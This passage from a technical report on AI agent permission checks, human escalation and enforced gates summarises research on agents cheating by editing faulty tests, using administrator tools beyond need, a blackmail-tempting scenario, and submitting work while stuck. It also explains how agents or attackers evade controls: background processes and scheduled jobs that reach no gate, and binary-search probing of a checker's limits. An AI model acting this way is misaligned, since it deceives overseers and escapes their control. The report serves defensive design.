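| Clarifying question | "Should the clean-up include business customers?" | The agent, with the new information |
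| Refusal | "I won't delete these records." | Nobody, because the task stops |
| Request for wider access | "Please raise my limit to 1,000 records." | The agent, for every later batch up to the new limit |

The user who asked for the clean-up can answer the clarifying question but has no authority to approve a batch of 600. A manager who approves one batch has not raised the limit for the next one. But some permission prompts include an "Always allow" button, which lets a person grant wider access when asked about only one action.

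### From trigger to answer

A request about the 600 records could go like this:

1. At 14:00 the checker returns "escalate", and the agent calls the approval tool with the identifier `q-73`.
2. The approval software looks up the stored query and sends the manager a message with the number of records, their closing dates, the result of the search for legal holds and a warning that nobody can undo the deletion.
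3. The agent checks for an answer every hour. Meanwhile it does any work that doesn't depend on the answer.
4. At 16:30 the manager approves the batch. The agent sends the deletion, and the program in front of the database checks the list of holds again before it runs the call.
5. If the manager had not answered by 14:00 the next day, the request would have expired. The agent would have left the records alone and told the user that they were still there.

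A system can also ask a person to decide after repeated refusals of an agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software stops the agent and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total.

At step 2, the manager may need to know about earlier actions as well as the proposed one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links the proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence. With this screen, a manager reviewing a request to delete 300 records would see that the agent had deleted another 300 that morning.

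A refusal needs a clear scope. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several permission requests. The agent carried on with another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. If the manager refuses the batch of 600, the agent might read this as "not all at once" and delete two batches of 300. The approval form could let the manager choose between refusing this call and refusing any deletion of these records, and the checker could apply that choice to later queries.

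When nobody answers, the right response depends on how much harm waiting would do. Old records can stay for another week, so the company can treat silence as a refusal and send a reminder or ask a deputy. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it can't ask anyone after repeated blocks, so Anthropic's software ends the process.

### When asking is worth the cost

The 500-record limit requires the agent to ask, but in other cases the agent must judge whether to ask. Suppose the company merged two customer accounts in 2018, and the policy doesn't specify whether a merger counts as closing an account. The agent thinks that a merger does count and that it is allowed to delete the old record.

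DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a rule for such cases. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's decision is right, *c*ᵥ the cost of acting on a wrong decision and *c*ₗ the cost of the person's time. The agent should escalate when the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of asking:

(1 − *p*) × *c*ᵥ > *c*ₗ, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c*ₗ / *c*ᵥ.

If the manager's time costs $10 and a wrongful deletion costs $500, the threshold for acting alone is 1 − 10/500, or 98 per cent. An agent that is right about merged accounts 95 per cent of the time should ask, because acting alone has an expected cost of 0.05 × $500 = $25, compared with $10 for asking.

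Suppose the agent is overconfident and believes it is right 99 per cent of the time. It calculates an expected cost of 0.01 × $500 = $5 and deletes the record without asking. Over 200 such decisions it wrongly deletes about ten records, which costs $5,000, while asking every time would have cost $2,000. The formula is correct, but the agent has put the wrong number into it. An agent that always overestimates its accuracy by four points behaves as if the threshold were 94 per cent instead of 98. One that underestimates its accuracy asks too often and wastes the manager's time.

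The rule is least useful when an error would be catastrophic. If a wrongful deletion could cost $100,000, the threshold rises to 99.99 per cent, and no agent can estimate its own accuracy that precisely. In such cases, it is safer to instruct the agent to always ask.

### How eight models decided

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used records of human decisions to test how language models make this choice. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

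Most runs included a hint about how accurate a simple statistical model was in similar cases. For example, the hint might mention that lenders had approved 91 per cent of applicants with credit scores above 700. All eight models escalated less when the hint gave a higher accuracy, but the accuracy at which they escalated half the time varied widely:

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalated half the time |
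|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |

GPT-5-mini usually acted on predictions that were barely better than a coin toss. A threshold over 100 per cent means that, on the fitted trend, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. These prompts did not mention costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But a company that replaced one model with another could get a very different number of requests.

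In runs without the hint, the researchers inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini's inferred confidence averaged 80 per cent, close to its actual accuracy of 78 per cent, but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

The researchers then tried to correct the behaviour of two models. They counted an error as four times as bad as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75 per cent. The table shows the percentage of decisions that matched that threshold.

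| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Costs stated in the prompt | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Both | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Further training worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that used the accuracy in the hint to calculate the expected cost. The trained model made almost every decision correctly, even about films, which the training had not covered. When they removed the hint, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and the share of correct decisions fell to about 84 per cent. At the four-to-one cost ratio, only 48 to 68 per cent were correct.

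The training had therefore taught the model the arithmetic but not how accurate its judgments were. A company can calculate that accuracy from its records. If the manager has agreed with 190 of the agent's last 200 judgments about merged accounts, the company can state in the prompt that the agent is 95 per cent accurate on them.

### What poor calibration costs

An agent is well calibrated if, among the decisions it considers 90 per cent likely to be right, about 90 per cent are right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyses a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one. Let *b* be the probability that the small model's answer is right, *q* the probability that the stronger model's answer would be right, *γ* the cost of handing over and *L* the cost of a wrong answer. Once the small model has finished its work, it should hand over if

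*b* < *q* − *γ* / *L*.

If the stronger model is never wrong, *q* is 1 and the threshold is unchanged. If it sometimes errs, the threshold falls, because asking helps less. In the merged accounts example, a manager who is right 96 per cent of the time lowers the threshold from 98 to 94 per cent, so an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time should act without asking.

Shaikh proves that, at this threshold, errors in the estimate of *b* add an average cost of at most *L* times their average size. If the estimates are off by four percentage points on average and a wrong answer costs $500, the added cost averages at most $20 per decision. More accurate estimates lower this limit, but a better threshold can't make up for a model that is confident when it is wrong.

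In a simulation, Shaikh made 30 per cent of the small model's failures look like successes. Overall accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent, and the share of tasks the model handed over fell from 47 to 37 per cent, even though it needed more help.

Most of the evidence in the paper comes from simulations that assume the theory's own model of uncertainty. The one test with real models covered 257 programming tasks. Handing 37 per cent of them from a small model to a stronger one raised accuracy from 62.3 to 74.7 per cent, but the stronger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one had failed. The test didn't vary calibration, and no people took part.

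### Noticing that something is missing

An agent can weigh the downsides of asking a person only if it has a doubt, and the agent that didn't know about the legal holds had none. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents notice that they are missing information.

The researchers took 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries, and put three to five gaps in each. Some gaps were missing information, such as a query that asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Others were ambiguous or contradictory instructions. Agents discovered many of the gaps only while working. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks when it had access to the databases, but only 11 per cent when it had just the task descriptions.

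Agents in the benchmark can ask for help through a tool named `ask_human()`, but a language model answers, not a person. The model compares the question with a list of the task's gaps and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The benchmark therefore tests clarifying questions, not escalation requests. Both require the agent to notice that it can't settle something alone.

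The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent can't earn a good Ask-F1 score by asking about everything. If a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, only four of which are relevant, its recall is 80 per cent, but its precision is 8 per cent and its Ask-F1 is 14.5 per cent.

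In the table, a task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. All figures are percentages.

| Model and tasks | Solved with all information | Solved with `ask_human()` | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
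| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

The GPT models asked too few questions, missed most of the gaps and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. On database tasks, Gemini found more gaps but asked broad questions, nearly two in three of which were irrelevant. Claude had the best balance on database tasks but the lowest precision on software tasks. In 45 per cent of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

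The everyday problem is smaller than the low completion rates suggest, because Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that an agent could neither guess nor research, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but the company may prefer an agent with high recall and a mediocre Ask-F1, for the same reason that the strict checker suited it better.

Agents can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarding questions about real gaps and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. Its precision, recall and completion rate all improved, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks.

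### Taking more access instead of asking

An agent that meets an obstacle may be able to get around it with another tool instead of asking a person. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents use more access than a task requires. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios gave the agent six tools, any of which could complete the task. Three had narrow permissions and three had broader ones, such as administrator rights. The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as connection failures.

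Six of the 11 models used a broader tool in more than 30 per cent of scenarios before trying all the narrow ones. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B but below 10 per cent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Faults made the behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of unnecessary access. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but the model's use of unnecessary access rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Instructions to prefer narrow tools helped somewhat, though less once those tools had failed. Training aimed at reducing unnecessary access cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0 per cent.

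The agents had permission to use every tool and no way to ask a person, so the study doesn't show whether they would have asked. It does give another reason to keep administrative tools away from a working agent. Without those tools, an agent whose `delete_records` call timed out would have to try again, report the fault or request wider access, which a person could refuse.

### A channel for raising concerns

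Some agents misbehave when they have no acceptable way to stop. In a 2025 experiment, Francesca Gomez gave ten models a channel for raising concerns in a simulated scenario designed to tempt agents into blackmail. The rate of harmful actions fell from 38.73 to 1.21 per cent, according to *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026).

The newer study tested the idea on programming problems with faulty tests that rejected some correct solutions. An agent could cheat by editing the tests or by writing a program that returned the expected answers without computing them. Some agents had a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both. Each condition had 360 runs across eight models.

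| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The policy alone reduced cheating more than the tool alone, and the combination worked best. With both, only two of the eight models ever cheated, both of them Gemini models. The agents didn't use the tool to avoid work, since they solved about as many problems with both measures (52.5 per cent) as with neither (50.6 per cent). A single sentence against cheating in the prompt reduced the rate only to 16.9 per cent.

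The study had only nine faulty problems, and Gomez left out six models that rarely cheated in a first test, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) had found a similar effect in coding agents given tests that contradicted the specification. When the agents could stop and flag the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

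The lack of an exit may also have contributed to the July attack on Hugging Face. Some of the agents' tasks were impossible as configured, and according to Gomez, OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four patterns behind their behaviour. The company running the clean-up should let the agent finish by reporting "409 records deleted, three referred to the legal department", and its developers shouldn't score that as a failure.

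### The person who has to answer

Asking a person to approve an action adds little protection if they approve it without reading the request. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

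In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

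Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers were not risking their own code, and might have taken more care if they had been. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of these cases, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

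Inattention also undermines the cost rule, which assumes that asking removes the risk of error. If the records manager caught 13.6 per cent of wrongful deletions, asking about the merged account would cut the expected loss only from $25 to $21.60. Each unnecessary request may also tire the manager and make them less attentive to the next one.

Many users stop permission prompts by giving the agent wider access. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns developers against treating repeated approvals as a user's preference, because they may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish.

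Even a careful person may lack the facts to decide. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in that study. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative.

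People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented but 3 per cent of its requests to run individual commands. Users may reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone. Still, one request that describes the whole batch of 600 records gives the manager a better chance to spot a problem than 600 separate prompts.

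The company should also include the cost of waiting for an answer in *c*ₗ. A day's delay hardly matters for old records, but it could be expensive if the agent were repairing a website that customers couldn't use. The manager's time is also limited. At ten minutes each, 20 requests a day would take more than three hours, and a manager with other work would probably start approving them without reading them.

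## Joining an optional check to an enforced gate

A records manager who approves requests without reading them can't catch an agent's mistakes, so the company also needs software that can block a deletion. The company can keep the optional check, since the two serve different purposes.

### What a gate removes from the chain

In the chain of four conditions, let *c*, *f*, *d* and *h* be the probabilities that the agent calls the check, describes an unsafe action faithfully, receives a denial and obeys it. The share of unsafe actions that the check stops is then

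*c* × *f* × *d* × *h*.

The table follows 1,000 unsafe actions through the chain, with invented probabilities.

| Step | Probability | Actions still on course to be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls the check | 0.90 | 900 |
| The query describes the real action | 0.95 | 855 |
| The checker denies it | 0.90 | 770 |
| The agent obeys | 0.95 | 731 |

The check stops 73 per cent of the unsafe actions. This figure is slightly low, because a checker may deny a badly described action anyway.

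For any action the gate checks, *c*, *f* and *h* no longer apply, which leaves only *d*. If the gate checks every action and refuses 90 per cent of the unsafe ones, the other 10 per cent still get through.

Few gates cover every action. If *g* is the share of unsafe actions that pass through the gate, the gate stops *g* × *d* of all unsafe actions. When *g* is 80 per cent, the gate stops 72 per cent, slightly fewer than the optional check stops on its own.

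With *g* at 95 per cent, the gate alone leaves 14.5 per cent of unsafe actions unblocked. Adding the optional check would reduce this to about 10.8 per cent if the agent called it for uncovered actions as reliably as for the others. That assumption is optimistic, since an agent that writes a script instead of calling `delete_records` may not call the check. For actions that pass through the gate, querying the same policy blocks no additional unsafe actions, but it lets the agent plan around the limit.

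### Checking every access

Complete mediation is security engineers' name for the ideal in which *g* is 100 per cent. The principle dates from the 1970s and requires a system to check authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, maintenance and recovery. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify who sent each request. Developers should also be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses an earlier result, because the authority may have changed since then.

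The simplest way for the company to get close to complete mediation is to give the database password only to the gate. A script that the agent writes then cannot log in. The company must also check its backups and maintenance jobs, since an agent that can edit a nightly clean-up job could use it to delete records.

### The combined design, step by step

With both tools in place, the clean-up goes like this:

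1. After the search, and before it emails any customers, the agent sends `check_permission` the 412 record numbers. The checker denies the batch and identifies the three records under legal hold.
2. The agent drops those three and queries the other 409. The checker allows them, so the agent sends the emails and archives the invoices.
3. The agent calls `delete_records`. The gate applies the same four rules to the numbers in the call, using the current list of holds. It does this whether or not the agent asked first.
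4. If the rules allow the deletion, the gate passes the call to the database. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives the rule, the reason and the blocked numbers, in the same format as a denied query.
5. If the batch needs the records manager's consent, the gate looks for an approval token for that exact batch and refuses the call without one.

If the legal department adds a hold between steps 2 and 3, one customer will have received a false email, but the record survives.

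The checker and the gate should run the same copy of the rules. If developers maintain two copies, the copies will come to differ. The checker may then allow a deletion that the gate refuses under a different rule, after the agent has already finished the emails. With one copy, the two verdicts on the same call can differ only if the facts have changed.

Early queries are still rare in products with enforced gates. In April 2026, Microsoft was exploring, but had not yet released, a feature that would have agents declare their plans so that its policy engine could validate them in advance.

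### Five published gates

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit sits between an agent's MCP client and the tool servers. Google's semantic governance policies use a language model to judge each proposed call, according to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*. *WriteGuard* (Roe-Meschke and Johnson) describes a gate that Cloudflare built for its own MCP servers. The other two are research systems. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates a new policy for each task, and *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) removes risky tools from the agent's view.

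The last column of the table considers how each gate might protect the three records under legal hold.

| Gate | What decides | What the agent receives after a refusal | Could it protect the three records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Fixed rules | A reason | With a custom rule that has access to the list of holds |
| Semantic governance policies | A language model | A reason | If the holds appear in the conversation or instructions |
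| WriteGuard | A setting for each tool | A blocked call | By disabling `delete_records` altogether |
| Sapien | A policy written from the user's request | The failed condition and its code | If the user's request mentions the holds |
| SafeMCP | A model that predicts the next state | A shorter list of tools, or an error | If the model predicts the harm |

None of them would protect the records as installed, because none comes with a list of the records under legal hold. The company would have to supply that list and a rule that uses it.

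Microsoft's draft specification *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) sets out the order of the toolkit's tests. The gateway refuses any tool on a deny list, then any tool missing from the allow list. Next it seeks approval for tools marked "sensitive", and finally checks whether the agent has used up its budget of calls. A call does not run while its approval is pending. One drawback of this order is that a manager may approve a call that the gateway then refuses because the budget is used up. The specification also says that unknown agents should start with no access to tools, yet by default an empty allow list permits every tool that is not on the deny list.

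In support of the toolkit, Microsoft cites an internal test of 60 prompts, 45 of them attacks. The rate of policy violations was 26.67 per cent when the safety rules were only in the prompt. This is evidence against relying on prompts, but the announcement gives no matching figure with the toolkit on. The toolkit also judges each call separately, so it would miss an agent that altered a closing date and then deleted the record.

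Google's gate intercepts the model's response before it reaches the agent's software. The judge compares each proposed call with the user's request and with rules that administrators write in plain English. If the call fails either test, a denial message replaces it. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* gives the example of a finance team's agent that reads a document containing hidden instructions to delete a folder of drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it. The system was still in preview in November 2026. Its verdicts may vary between runs, and it does not evaluate streamed responses, which arrive in pieces as the model generates them.

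WriteGuard puts each tool in one of four risk tiers, from "read only" to "critical". At Cloudflare, merging code usually triggers a deployment, so the company has disabled the merge tool for agents. Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain that Cloudflare could not rely on controls in the agent's own software, because those controls behave inconsistently and users can switch them off. For less risky writes, WriteGuard labels each change as an agent's work and logs it.

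Roe-Meschke and Johnson open with an imagined agent that closes thousands of tickets under an engineer's name. Closing a ticket is presumably a "contained write", like updating any other field, so WriteGuard would make the agent easy to find but would not stop it.

SafeMCP acts before the agent chooses a tool. After each proposed call, a trained model predicts the resulting state and identifies tools that could then cause irreversible harm. SafeMCP leaves those tools out of the next list the agent sees. In one example, an agent with administrator access would have disabled a firewall, but without the tool to do so, it configured specific ports instead. A second layer blocks the current call if the predicted state is unsafe. Hiding a tool avoids a wasted attempt but also prevents its permitted uses. For the company, hiding `delete_records` would protect the three held records but prevent the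 409 permitted deletions. The agent would also receive no explanation to pass on to the user.

### Showing the agent the policy

Sapien comes closest to the combined design. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy for the task using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy might require the agent to read the invoice list first, then pay only Acme and only the amount on the invoice. The agent sees the policy, which serves much the same purpose as an early query. Software checks every call against the policy and, if it refuses one, reports which condition failed to the agent.

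Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent. They counted an attack as blocked only if no sequence of calls allowed by the policy could achieve it. They used AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a set of 108 longer tasks involving 32 applications, and compared Sapien with a simple list of permitted tools for each task.

| Test | Attacks blocked by a list of tools | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
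|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The list did badly on Toolathlon because the attacks there used tools the task itself needed. Most attacks that got past Sapien depended on the meaning of a text, such as a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write.

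With Sapien, agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did without a policy. On Toolathlon tasks that the agent completed both ways, it needed 19.9 per cent fewer turns with Sapien, perhaps because the policy also served as a plan. The experiment does not separate the effect of seeing the policy from the effect of enforcing it.

Sapien's policy reflects what the user asked for, which may differ from what the company permits. Tiffany and colleagues note that if a user names the wrong file to delete, Sapien has no basis for blocking the deletion. If a user asks to delete all old records, the policy would allow it even for records under legal hold, so the company needs a separate gate to enforce its own rules.

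### Actions that reach no gate

Sapien's security figures also assume that no action can bypass it. Toyoda and colleagues examined how realistic that is. For the 15 paths from an agent's software to its effects, they worked out which ones a control can check from different positions:

| Position of the control | Paths it always checks, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tool servers | 1 |
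| Gateway that also handles local tool servers | 3 |
| Permission checks inside the agent's software | 5 |
| Kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 |

Five paths bypass every gate placed outside the kernel, even when those gates are combined. One is a background process that keeps running after the call that started it ends. Another is a job that the agent gives a scheduler to run later.

They then tested real controls with a fixed set of 15 actions, seven of them tool calls, while a separate sensor recorded what the operating system did. With both a gateway and permission checks in the agent's software, all seven tool calls were checked. The other eight actions, which included writing files and opening network connections, took effect without a check.

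A control in the kernel produced nearly the opposite result. It allowed six actions, denied one and missed eight, including all seven tool calls. This product had no hook in the right place to check tool calls, although the analysis had suggested that a kernel control could check them. Together, the two set-ups would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. The remaining action was a network message, which a gateway set-up that blocked direct connections stopped in another run.

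But a kernel control can't replace the company's gate. It may detect that a program opened a file or contacted the database, but not which customers' records the call would delete. Toyoda and colleagues also replayed the actions without a language model and covered only four of the 15 paths, so their results show which actions a control can miss, but not how often agents take them.

### When the gate breaks or gets it wrong

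When a gate crashes or loses its connection to the list of holds, it can either fail open, letting the call run unchecked, or fail closed, blocking the call. Microsoft's specification requires every component to deny on error. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) instead record the error and let the call through, so that a programming mistake does not block legitimate work.

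If errors affect 1 per cent of calls at random, failing open lowers the gate's coverage by only one percentage point. But failures may not be random. An attacker who finds an input that crashes the gate can send it with every forbidden call.

Whether the gate should fail open or fail closed depends on the action. A company can let searches continue while the gate is down and refuse deletions until it recovers. For an agent that repairs a website during an outage, failing closed might prolong the outage, so a person should be able to take over.

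A working gate can also refuse calls wrongly. Reddy and colleagues tested four gates on the airline tasks from τ²-bench, where a tool will carry out any well-formed call even if the policy forbids it. With an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a larger repeat found almost the same gain. In a pooled audit, the cancellation rule was right in all 161 of its refusals, but the baggage rule was right in only 2 of 42. The cancellation rule was also the only one whose removal lowered success.

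An agent can ignore a mistaken denial from an optional check, but a mistaken denial from an enforced gate blocks legitimate work every time. The company should therefore test each rule separately before enforcing any of them. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* recommends first running access controls in an audit mode and reviewing a report of the calls they would have blocked.

Gates added no measurable benefit on retail tasks, where the tools already rejected most forbidden calls. The company could likewise build its rules into `delete_records`, so that the tool itself enforces them on the calls it receives.

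### Delay and lost work

A gate that applies fixed rules adds very little delay. Microsoft reports less than a millisecond per call for typical rules, and Sapien's coded checks were as fast. Language models take much longer. Sapien spent an average of 148 seconds writing the policy for each Toolathlon task, and the average task took 679 seconds, compared with 548 without a policy. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took up about two-thirds of the total time. Requiring a predictor before each action also multiplied token use sixfold in the office tasks Zhao and colleagues studied.

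Refusals also take time because the model has to run again after each one. How well agents recovered depended on what Sapien had blocked. On Toolathlon, they resolved 84 per cent of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refusals led to an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 task runs with a refusal failed. The gate had usually blocked the one call the AgentDojo task required, so the agent either repeated the call or gave up. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

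Under the combined design, the agent still can't complete a task that the policy rules out, but an early query lets it find this out before doing the rest of the work. After a second refusal for the same reason, the agent should stop and report the problem.

### What the answers reveal

An attacker can use the checker to find the gate's limits. Suppose an attacker controls the company's agent and wants to know how many records it can delete at once without consent. By testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time, the agent can find any limit between 1 and 10,000 in at most 14 queries, without deleting a record. If the limit is 500, it can then delete 500 records at a time. Finding the limit through the gate alone would be riskier for the attacker, because some of the test calls would delete records and might alert someone.

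Denials can also disclose facts. If a denial includes the reason that record 10517 is under a legal hold, the agent and anyone who controls it learn that a lawsuit involves this customer. Toyoda and colleagues mention published research on causality laundering, an attack that extracts information from denials.

Keeping the rules secret would make the agent less useful without making the gate much stronger, since an attacker can still learn from refusals. Security engineers have long held that protection should depend on secret keys and passwords rather than on keeping the design secret. Sapien's block rates of 62 to 95 per cent support this, because the simulated attacker that searched for a way through had a copy of the policy.

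Disclosing the rules through an optional check is more dangerous without an enforced gate, because an attacker can learn the limits and nothing stops the attacker from exceeding them. Disclosure also matters more for rules meant to detect misconduct, such as the payment amount that triggers a fraud review. A company can reasonably leave those rules out of the checker's answers.

For most other rules, the company can explain the limit but withhold sensitive facts. The agent needs the three record numbers to correct its batch, but it doesn't need to know about the lawsuit, so the stated reason could be "protected record, contact the legal department". The company should also limit how many queries an agent can send and look for patterns such as a series of batches that close in on 500.

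### When an optional check may be enough

With the invented probabilities, a gate that covers every action stops 17 more of every 100 unsafe actions than the optional check does. If an agent proposes 50 unsafe actions a year and each takes $20 of staff time to reverse, the gate saves about $170 a year more than the check, which would hardly cover the cost of building it. If each action instead destroys evidence worth $100,000 in a lawsuit, the gate saves about $850,000 a year more.

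This calculation assumes that the agent behaves as it did when the company measured it. That may be reasonable for an agent that works only with the company's own text and has a good record of asking and obeying. In Xia's experiment, requiring an approval token did not reduce violations by two models that already asked almost every time. But if the agent reads emails or web pages, a hidden instruction could push *c* or *h* close to zero, and the optional check would stop almost nothing. The instruction would not affect a gate with fixed rules in the same way.

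An optional check alone is therefore sensible when mistakes are easy to reverse and outsiders can't influence the agent. It may also be the only choice when a rule, such as a software team's preference for one way of organising its code, doesn't identify a specific action to block. For `delete_records`, the company needs the gate, but an optional check can provide some protection while the gate is still in audit mode.
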